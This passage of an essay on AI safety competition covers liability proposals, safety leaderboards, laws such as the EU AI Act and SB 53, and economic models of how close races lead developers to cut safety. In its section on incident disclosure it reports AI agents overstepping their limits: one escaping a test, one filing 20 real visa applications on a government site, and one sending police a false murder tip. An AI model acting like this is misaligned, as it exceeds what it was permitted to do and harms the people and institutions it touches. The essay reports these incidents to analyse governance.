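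Victims would also find negligence hard to prove, because the developer holds most of the evidence about how it designed and tested its model. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls this an impossible burden. Under strict liability, the developer, which knows the most about its model, decides which precautions are worth their cost. Some lawyers think negligence is easier to prove than that report suggests. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light.

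Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence suits can still push companies towards better testing, as they have in computer security. Porcaro concedes that strict liability traditionally covers physical harm, while the breaches so far have involved data.

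The Future of Life Institute has proposed a model bill for American states that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers could not shift this liability to customers by contract. If a developer released a model for anyone to download, it would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Nothing reported about the Hugging Face breach comes near the bill's thresholds for catastrophic harm. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would not apply to dangerous models trained with fewer.

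The Trump administration embraced liability as an alternative to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies. On 9 October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But it is far from clear that existing law is enough. The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person "and yet no one could be liable" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

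Two proposals in Congress that autumn differed on whether reasonable care should protect a developer from liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill, limited to hacking, that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models. The bill carries criminal as well as civil liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Its purpose, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), is to make it easier for third parties to sue, whose losses a developer otherwise has least reason to consider.

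Strict liability also has drawbacks. Kahn notes that it might not work, might discourage companies from releasing open models, and might push AI developers into their customers' lines of business. The risk that it won't work is serious for the largest disasters, because no company can pay more than it has. If the developer in the example were worth only $400 million, the test would save it at most $8 million on average, so it would still not spend the $10 million. Liability therefore works better on a rich leader than on a struggling company in last place, which may have little left to lose.

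Insurance could help, because insurers have their own reasons to charge careless developers more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but it treats catastrophic losses as a separate problem.

Customers who demand safety would help reduce harm to themselves. For example, a bank can insist on a contract that makes the developer pay if the model leaks the bank's data. But people who aren't customers, such as a stranger whose computer the model attacks, can't negotiate that protection because they have no contract with the developer.

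### Ignoring a ranking

A discouraged MovieLens member could leave, but a developer at the bottom of a safety leaderboard can ignore the ranking and keep selling its models. The last-place claim is about people who tried and then gave up, whereas this developer may never have tried to rank well. Outsiders would find it hard to tell indifference from discouragement, since both leave a company ranked low.

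The claim that close rivals spur each other to improve is also weaker if developers don't care about their rank. Two developers might stay half a grade apart on safety for years without either trying to pass the other. A capability leaderboard is harder to ignore when customers consult it, although a company that does badly on one can advertise its place on another.

A developer can also withhold the information that graders need. Fischer and Presta (2026) observed in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide what, when and how to report after an AI system breaks out of a test. The research organisation GovAI found in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public had learned of recent incidents only through independent research, government evaluators, the AI companies themselves and the companies their agents had breached.

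Openness can hurt a developer in a comparison. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. One of its AI agents, unable to load a practice form during a test, found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications. An agent had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Kahn reported that Anthropic seemed to have found the incidents while reviewing old logs. A rival that never searched its logs would have had nothing to disclose and might look safer. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, by the software company Emergent, reports that the Super Intelligence Force later urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. That would reduce the legal risk of being honest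 with regulators, but a leaderboard would also have to avoid penalizing developers for disclosing incidents.

A developer would lose money by ignoring a safety leaderboard if large customers refused to buy from developers below a certain grade, or if insurers based premiums on grades. An industry body could have a similar effect. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that the administration, which had signed an accord with six frontier developers, might let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. If government contracts required membership, developers could hardly ignore its verdicts. However, the members would be writing their own standards and might set them low.

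### Legal duties

The law can also set a minimum safety standard that a developer passes or fails regardless of how others score, like a pass mark in a class. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that employers often restrict what workers may do when performance is hard to measure. A legal duty to test a model similarly forbids developers from skipping the tests to save time.

It matters a great deal that such a duty also applies to rivals. In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and suggested that legally binding safety standards would need government support. Bessent answered that the companies "can slow down any time they want to". They can, but one that does so alone loses ground to whoever is just behind it, and a common rule removes that disadvantage.

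The European Union's AI Act comes closest to such a rule. Its strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models itself, restricting their sale, and fining a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. GovAI points out that the Act does not require an independent investigation after an incident.

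California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of serious danger. A violation can cost up to $1 million, whereas the European maximum for a company with revenue of $10 billion would be about $300 million.

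SB 53 requires a large developer to keep its commitments but lets it choose what they are. A developer that invokes a competitor clause in its framework still complies with the law, so a framework meant to resist pressure from a close race can allow the developer to yield to it. The threshold for reporting is also high. GovAI notes that Californian officials did not consider the Hugging Face breach serious enough to require a report under the state's rules, although OpenAI did notify the EU.

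Giving the US government access to AI models before their release is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but expressly did not require a license. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the outcome a "de facto" licensing system. If every leading developer has to wait, none can gain a place on the leaderboard by rushing its tests during those weeks. But a developer that doubts its rivals will wait still has the usual incentive to rush.

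Federal guidance on incidents is voluntary too. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) lists ten practices, including monitoring agents for unexpected activity, checking containment before restarting them and notifying the government. Kahn considered the task force's order to disclose incidents the closest the administration had come to a mandate.

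These laws and policies affect some ranks more than others. SB 53 exempts companies with lower revenue from its publication duties, and a weaker developer may never build a model advanced enough for the federal government to ask about. The company in last place on a capability leaderboard may have the fewest duties and the least to lose in court.

Congress was considering firmer rules. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a draft that would make large developers publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that Senate negotiators were debating in September a duty to design AI products to prevent catastrophic risks and a government power to block certain models, with a role for the federal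 courts. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, so California could lose its own rules in exchange for federal ones.

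## Economic models of close races and of cutting safety to win

A company in a close race has to decide how much to spend on winning and how much care to give up for speed. Economists have studied the spending decision for decades, and their standard model supports both the proximity claim and the last-place claim. Models that add a choice about safety are newer, and their results differ, mostly because of different assumptions about luck, what rivals can see, and how much a company loses by coming second.

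### Why evenly matched firms spend more

Take two firms competing for a prize worth *V*, such as a large contract. They put in *x*₁ and *x*₂ units of effort, at a cost of *c*₁ and *c*₂ per unit, and the first firm wins with probability

*x*₁ / (*x*₁ + *x*₂).

In some economic models of competition, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so a firm that supplies three quarters of the effort wins three times in four. The economist Gordon Tullock set out contests of this kind in 1980, and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a version of his formula to divide profits between rival AI developers.

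The first firm's expected profit is *V*·*x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *c*₁*x*₁. It should keep adding effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly what the unit costs, and so should its rival:

*V*·*x*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = *c*₁ and *V*·*x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = *c*₂.

Dividing one equation by the other gives *c*₁*x*₁ = *c*₂*x*₂, so both firms spend the same amount of money, although the firm with lower costs gets more effort for it. Adding the equations gives a total effort of *V*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). Substituting that total back in, each firm spends

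*V*·*c*₁*c*₂ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)².

| Weaker firm's cost ÷ stronger firm's cost | Spending by each firm | Weaker firm's chance of winning | Weaker firm's expected profit | Stronger firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25*V* | 50% | 0.25*V* | 0.25*V* |
| 3 | 0.1875*V* | 25% | 0.0625*V* | 0.5625*V* |
| 9 | 0.09*V* | 10% | 0.01*V* | 0.81*V* |

When one firm's costs are nine times the other's, each spends about a third as much as evenly matched firms would. The last-place claim covers only the weaker firm, but the discouragement effect also applies to the stronger one, which can spend less because it will probably win anyway.

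The costs in the formula measure how well a firm turns money into progress, not its place in a ranking. If the cost ratio is nine, the formula predicts little effort from either firm, however close their scores are. The contest also happens only once. In patent-race models from the 1980s, firms could watch each other's progress and respond, which is closer to following a leaderboard. According to Fudenberg and Koh, firms that fell behind in those models also became discouraged.

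### Level rivals and innovation

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) applied similar reasoning to whole industries in *Competition and Innovation*. In their model, each industry has two firms, which are either level in technology or one step apart. A firm one step ahead earns a profit π and the laggard earns nothing. Two level firms can each earn up to half of π by not undercutting each other, but they earn less as competition gets fiercer.

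When competition is fierce, firms that are level with each other earn almost nothing. They therefore have more to gain by pulling ahead, while a laggard has less reason to catch up, because it would then earn almost nothing too.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. If π is 0.5 and firms cannot copy each other, the model's formulas give a level firm an innovation rate of 0.71 when the two firms collude as much as they can and 1.00 when they compete as hard as they can. The laggard's rate falls from 0.52 to 0.41 over the same range. Across a whole economy, the two effects produce an inverted U, in which more competition at first raises innovation and later lowers it.

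To test this, Aghion and colleagues counted the patents of 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited often. They measured competition in 17 industries by how thin profit margins were. They found the inverted U, with its peak near the middle of the data. Because innovation can itself change how competitive an industry is, they also used outside changes, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations and the European single market, and found much the same curve. Industries whose firms had similar productivity patented more at every level of competition.

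The result for level industries is the one that bears on the proximity claim, and it is weaker than the rest. Privatisation and the single market changed how hard firms competed, but nothing comparable changed how closely matched they were, so industries with evenly matched firms may patent more for some other reason. Still, the evidence comes from real companies over two decades and agrees with the contest formula.

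It also suggests that a close race may not stay close, because firms that innovate to escape their rivals sometimes succeed. In the British data, the more competitive industries had wider productivity gaps between firms.

### Gambling from behind

A firm that cannot win by working harder may still win by taking a risk. Suppose the leader will score 100, and careful work would bring the laggard to 90. A riskier method would give the laggard 110 a quarter of the time and 50 otherwise. The gamble lowers its average score from 90 to 65 but raises its chance of winning from zero to 25%. If only the winner gets paid, the gamble is the better choice, because a losing firm earns nothing whether it scores 50 or 90.

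The leader has no reason to cut safety, since careful work already wins, and neither does the laggard if second place is well rewarded. Laboratory tournaments fit this pattern. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) summarises research in which people took more risks when they were unlikely to win and when the winner took more of the prize.

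Research is expensive and skipping a safety test saves money, so a discouraged developer could cut both its research and its safety testing. In the previous section's multitask example, a developer that had given up on the race moved its resources into safety, but the example assumed that the developer would not gamble.

### A race in which teams choose how careful to be

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model of an AI race that most later ones start from. It imagines several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI, and works as follows:

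1. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first and wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for the hostility between teams.

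When *e* = 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams can't increase their capability in this model, so they can raise their scores only by giving up safety. Dropping every precaution adds at most one point, so capability usually decides the race when μ is large.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the runner-up has to go below a safety level of *s* − Δ, so the best it can expect from winning is just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It will hold back as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which rearranges to

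*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead is greater than *e*. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up could overtake it by cutting safety.

If hostility is 0.8 and the leader has a small lead of 0.08, its safety is 0.08/0.8 = 0.1, so the race ends in disaster 90% of the time. With a large lead of 0.6, its safety is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. With a lead of 0.8 or more, the leader can be completely safe. The units are arbitrary, so these percentages are not forecasts, but they show how strongly the model's result depends on the size of the lead.

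The proximity claim is about effort. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams do no more research when a rival is close, and the danger comes only from how much safety they are willing to give up.

### What a public ranking reveals

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. A leaderboard moves developers towards the last of these. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

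| Hostility (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 67% | 52% |

Having no information is always safest, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. When rivals are very hostile and ability matters a lot, public information is the most dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. With public information, the winner is reckless whenever the top two teams are close, which happens more often. Adding teams makes close finishes even more likely. In the middle row, going from two teams to five would raise the chance of disaster with public information from 23% to 45%.

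When hostility is lower, as in the last row, publishing every team's capability can reduce the danger, because some teams find out that their lead is big enough for them to slow down.

A capability leaderboard only roughly matches the public case. It ranks models that developers have already released, so it shows something like the score after any safety cuts and leaves out stronger models that are still internal. Developers can also test each other's products without a leaderboard. The leaderboard may matter more through its effect on customers and investors. If they leave whichever developer comes second, they raise the hostility *e*, which always reduces safety in this model.

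### How much luck there is

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a formula that leaves room for luck. If two rivals have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 1, a lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time. At *m* = 6 the same lead wins 95% of the time, and a lead of 0.1 wins 65%. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns back into the original.

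Races are usually more dangerous when small leads are decisive, because giving up a little safety then greatly improves the chance of winning. The role of luck also affects whether publishing everyone's capability is more dangerous than secrecy. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with hostility at 0.9, publishing is more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, publishing does more good by leading distant rivals to relax than harm by leading close rivals to hurry.

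Much therefore depends on how many buyers a small lead attracts. A leaderboard that reveals a two-point gap should do little damage if buyers hardly notice the gap, but the older, more pessimistic model applies if they all switch to the leader.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, everyone could see how close the rivals were, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. Secrecy also led to a race. American intelligence believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. When it learned otherwise in 1961, the United States had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had four. A few cases picked to match a model cannot confirm it, but the missile race illustrates that wrong guesses about a rival can be as dangerous as accurate ones.

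In another extension, the loser's precautions count as well as the winner's. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the more the loser's safety matters, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side bears only part of the consequences of its carelessness. This extension is closer to the AI industry, where lower-ranked developers also release models that can cause harm.

### The capable laggard

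In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger gap between rivals is always safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that the effect of a gap depends on how the laggard responds. They compare the rivals to runners near the end of a race. Two who are neck and neck each have a fair chance of winning honestly, and a runner far behind gives up, but one who is only somewhat behind may see a shortcut as the only hope of winning.

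Their model describes states developing a dangerous technology. Each side's knowledge grows randomly over time, and in every period it can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. A side that has just learned to build something is more likely to cause a disaster with it than one that has reached the next level of knowledge. Catching up therefore lets the side that is behind deploy the same capability more safely.

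A simplified version of the laggard's decision explains the result. Say a win is worth 0, a loss −*e* and a disaster −1, and the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has some chance of winning and some chance of causing a disaster. Let *p* be the two chances added together and *d* the chance of disaster alone. Compared with waiting, deploying gains it

*ep* − *d*.

Suppose hostility is 0.8, the chance of winning is 39% and the chance of disaster is 11%. The gain from gambling is 0.8 × (0.39 + 0.11) − 0.11 = 0.29, so the laggard gambles. If its technology is so poor that the chance of winning is only 1%, the gain is 0.8 × (0.01 + 0.11) − 0.11 = −0.014, so it waits. It also waits if its technology is good but hostility is only 0.2.

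The full model gives the same pattern. A gap is more dangerous than a tie when hostility is high and the laggard has a decent chance of winning with what it has, but a tie is more dangerous when hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak. Stafford and colleagues had great powers in mind, and software companies presumably hate losing to each other less than the United States and the Soviet Union did. That would make a close race the greater worry in most of the AI industry. A start-up that faces bankruptcy if it doesn't catch up may be an exception.

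In the same model, safety research can raise the overall chance of a disaster. In an example with hostility at 0.3, both sides hold off if their most powerful version would cause a disaster more than about 20% of the time, and both deploy it at once if the figure is below about 17%. Research that lowered that figure from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both sides to deploy, making a disaster more likely. Further investment in safety helps reliably only once the technology is safe enough that the rivals would already deploy it.

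Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants chose each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. A setback became more likely the more often a participant chose the unsafe option, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

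The experiment did not support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants and found that the odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubled after the rival had made one. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter.

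That last finding, the one behind the title, is fragile. It is barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out what people did in the first round (p = 0.113). For participants who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. The rules also encourage participants who are behind to gamble. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which had language models play the same game, explains that a participant who finishes behind never faces the setback. A real company that caused an accident while in last place would still face the consequences.

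The sensitivity to the rival's last move is better supported, and it fits theory. Han and other researchers have long modelled AI races as populations of simple strategies, in which the more profitable ones spread. The version for this experiment includes strategies that copy the rival's previous choice. When the private risk is low, developers who are always unsafe take over. At intermediate risk, the most successful strategy starts unsafe and then copies, and at high risk it starts safe and then copies. Both safe and unsafe choices can therefore spread between rivals, and the first move has lasting effects.

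### Races that firms can pause

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses a safety level once and never revises it. Real developers can watch each other and adjust, and several models from 2026 allow for this.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at its own steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when that risk is low. When it is high, the leader stops at a certain distance and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up, while the follower keeps racing. Firms that draw level pause together unless they are already too far past the safe point. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may race or hold back,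 depending on what each expects the other to do.

In the paper's model, two level firms at the edge of safety do better by pacing than by racing if the danger of racing, expressed as a constant yearly risk, is at least (1 − *g*)*q*. Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and *q* is the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance at top speed. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, the threshold is a 5% yearly chance of disaster. A close race need not be reckless, but both firms have to believe the danger is above the threshold.

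Information has the opposite effect here to the one Armstrong and colleagues found. If firms can hide their progress until they release a product, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone reacts. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh in which a firm that stops can't start again, has a similar result. Both firms stop in time if each sees immediately when the other stops, but they may race until disaster if they find out very slowly. But when firms only half trust each other, finding out somewhat faster can make things worse at first, since each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped.

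A leaderboard would not provide the information needed in these economic models, because it shows an AI system's capability only at release. A developer that secretly continues development will appear to have paused until its next launch.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how much racing shortens the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three equal developers divide their computing power among research, safety and customers. Each improves its odds of commercial leadership by going faster, but counts only its own share of the added danger. Racing developers take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, with a chance of about 4%.

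The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that developers would choose to race. The model is therefore not evidence that real companies race this hard. It is most useful for comparing safety spending with slowing down. If all three developers raised safety from 5% to 25% of their computing power and kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. Putting more money and computing power into safety helps much less in the model than slowing down, partly because Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power for safety makes learning only 1.5 times as fast.

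More competitors generally make matters worse. Gan finds that each developer races harder as their number grows. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, according to an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy.

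A leader may also be able to prevent a race by making a deal with a laggard. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard promises not to pursue the dangerous technology. When the reward for winning is high, the deal prevents a race only if the gap between the two falls within a certain range.

### Assumptions that reverse the result

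The prediction that close rivals cut safety rests on a few assumptions, most importantly that safety slows a developer down without helping it win. In an online discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, *AI arms race*, one reader objected that developers need at least some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. Gan's model does not account for this, because in it what customers buy does not affect the developers' final reward.

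A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each unit of safety still costs one point of score but wins back *b* points because customers like it. The score becomes *c* − (1 − *b*)*s*, and the same reasoning as before gives the leader a safety level of

Δ / ((1 − *b*)*e*), up to a maximum of 1.

With hostility at 0.8 and the small lead of 0.08, safety was 0.1. If customers restore half the score that a team loses to safety (*b* = 0.5), safety doubles to 0.2, which is still very low. If they restore nine tenths, it reaches 1. If *b* is greater than 1, safety raises the score, so every team chooses complete safety and a close race does no harm.

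How much a developer loses by coming second matters in the same way. Reducing hostility from 0.8 to 0.08 would also make the leader with the small lead completely safe. A market that supports several profitable developers is therefore less dangerous than a winner-takes-all market, even if scores are equally close in both.

Being first may not be an advantage either. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two firms that can release a new AI system now or test it privately and release it later. The first to release gains a larger share of the market, which can push both into releasing too early. But a release also shows everyone whether the technology is safe, and the firms' systems are similar, so each would prefer the other to take the risk of going first. When the technology is fairly likely to be safe, the firms rush. When its safety is more doubtful,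 they may both wait, even if releasing would increase their combined profit. This depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, which is realistic for a faulty chatbot but less so for a model that anyone can download.

Each of these escapes works better for some kinds of safety than for others. Customers pay mainly for protection from harm to themselves, so *b* is probably high for reliability and privacy but may be close to zero for tests of whether a model would help a stranger make a biological weapon. Two developers a few points apart could compete to make their models more reliable while both cut back on the tests their customers never see.

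## How close the leading developers are and what a higher place is worth

The contest models predict that evenly matched rivals spend more than uneven ones, and that a small lead is dangerous when it brings a large reward. To apply them to AI developers, we need to know how close the companies are and how much a higher place is worth. The leading companies are close, although the leaderboards differ on which companies those are. The value of a higher place is much harder to establish, because most people who call rank valuable don't measure its value.

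### From votes to ratings

Arena has to turn millions of votes between pairs of answers into one table. It began with the Elo system that chess players use. It later moved to the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is better suited to statistical estimation, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper on the platform's methods. Each AI model gets a rating *R*, and the chance that a voter prefers model 1 to model 2 is

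1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)).

A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C. The ratings that fit put A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. A is therefore 200 points above C, so its expected win rate against C is 76%, even if no voter has compared the two. This lets Arena rank 427 models without matching every pair. The method assumes that preferences combine in this way, and it would mislead if C happened to be good at exactly what A does badly.

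Only the differences between Arena ratings matter, since adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave each prediction unchanged. Gaps expressed as percentages therefore mean little. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, describes the top American model's 39-point lead over the top Chinese one as 2.7%. It is more useful to say that, according to the rating formula, voters should prefer the American model 56% of the time.

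| Gap in points | Expected wins for the higher model | Where the gap occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51% | First and second models, November 2026 |
| 15 | 52% | Google's and Meta's best models, November 2026 |
| 22 | 53% | First and fourth developers, March 2026 |
| 69 | 60% | Gemini 4 Carbon and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, November 2026 |
| 97 | 64% | First and fourth developers, about a year before March 2026 |
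| 168 | 72% | Anthropic and Meta, March 2026 |
| 205 | 76% | OpenAI and Google, early 2023 |

Ratings also have a margin of error, which shrinks as votes accumulate. On 5 December 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) listed a Google model first with 1,491 points and an xAI model second with 1,481, each give or take 7. Google's true rating could have been as low as 1,484 and xAI's as high as 1,488, so the order was uncertain. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each place, which gives the best and worst rank that the margins allow. The xAI model's spread ran from first to third, and the spread of the highest-ranked OpenAI model, in sixth place, ran from third to tenth.

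Checking whether the margins overlap is a cautious way to test for a tie. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the margin on the difference between them is √(7² + 7²), or about 9.9 points, so the 10-point lead is just outside that margin. A 5-point lead would have been a tie by either test.

### The top of the table

On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on Arena's text leaderboard with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of second place. Google also held second and third place. Its nearest rival was Meta, with 1,512 points, and Anthropic's best model had 1,507. On questions about software and IT, Gemini 4 Carbon led the next model by one point.

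The leading developers have only recently become this close, according to Stanford HAI's figures. In early 2023 OpenAI's best model was 205 points above Google's. By the institute's 2025 report, the top four developers were within about 97 points of each other. By March 2026 the top four were within 25, with Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. The gap between the best closed model and the best model that anyone can download has not narrowed steadily. It fell from 174 points in May 2023 to 7 in August 2024, then widened to 49.

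The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses benchmarks instead of votes, also has close rivals at the top, but different ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 5-point lead equals about four months of progress. But on 17 November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was already roughly level with Fable 5.2.

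Short leads have become normal. GPT-4 topped the Epoch index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. Some changes of leader are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. But in Epoch AI's own table, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 161.3 to 161.0, and both models have an uncertainty range of about 158 to 170.

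First place on the Artificial Analysis index has moved around just as much. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led at the start of 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then took first place, four points ahead of Anthropic, as reported in The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took the lead in the summer, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Google regained it on 28 October with Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could access at the time, as Artificial Analysis announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. By 18 November, three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, and Artificial Analysis found that Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon was only slightly better than Carbon.

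Some of this movement comes from changes to the index. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis upgraded three of its tests, dropped another and gave more weight to tasks that models carry out as agents. Scores of 57 in February and 61 in August are therefore not on the same scale, and a company can lose a place because the tests changed. Artificial Analysis issued another version in October.

The proximity claim requires close competitors. At any one time there are three or four, but which developers they are depends on the leaderboard. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index and shared the top of Epoch's, but was eighth on Arena's text table. OpenAI had no model in Arena's top 15, although GPT-6 Astra had been on the table since September. An OpenAI executive would see a tie on Epoch's index but a deficit of at least 34 points on Arena.

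### The developers behind them

Further down, the gaps are larger but rarely too large to close. Gaps in Epoch AI's scores for models released up to mid-June 2026 can be roughly converted into time at the rate of 14 points a year.

| Developer and model | Score | Points behind the leader | Approximate months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | less than 1 |
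| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 6 |
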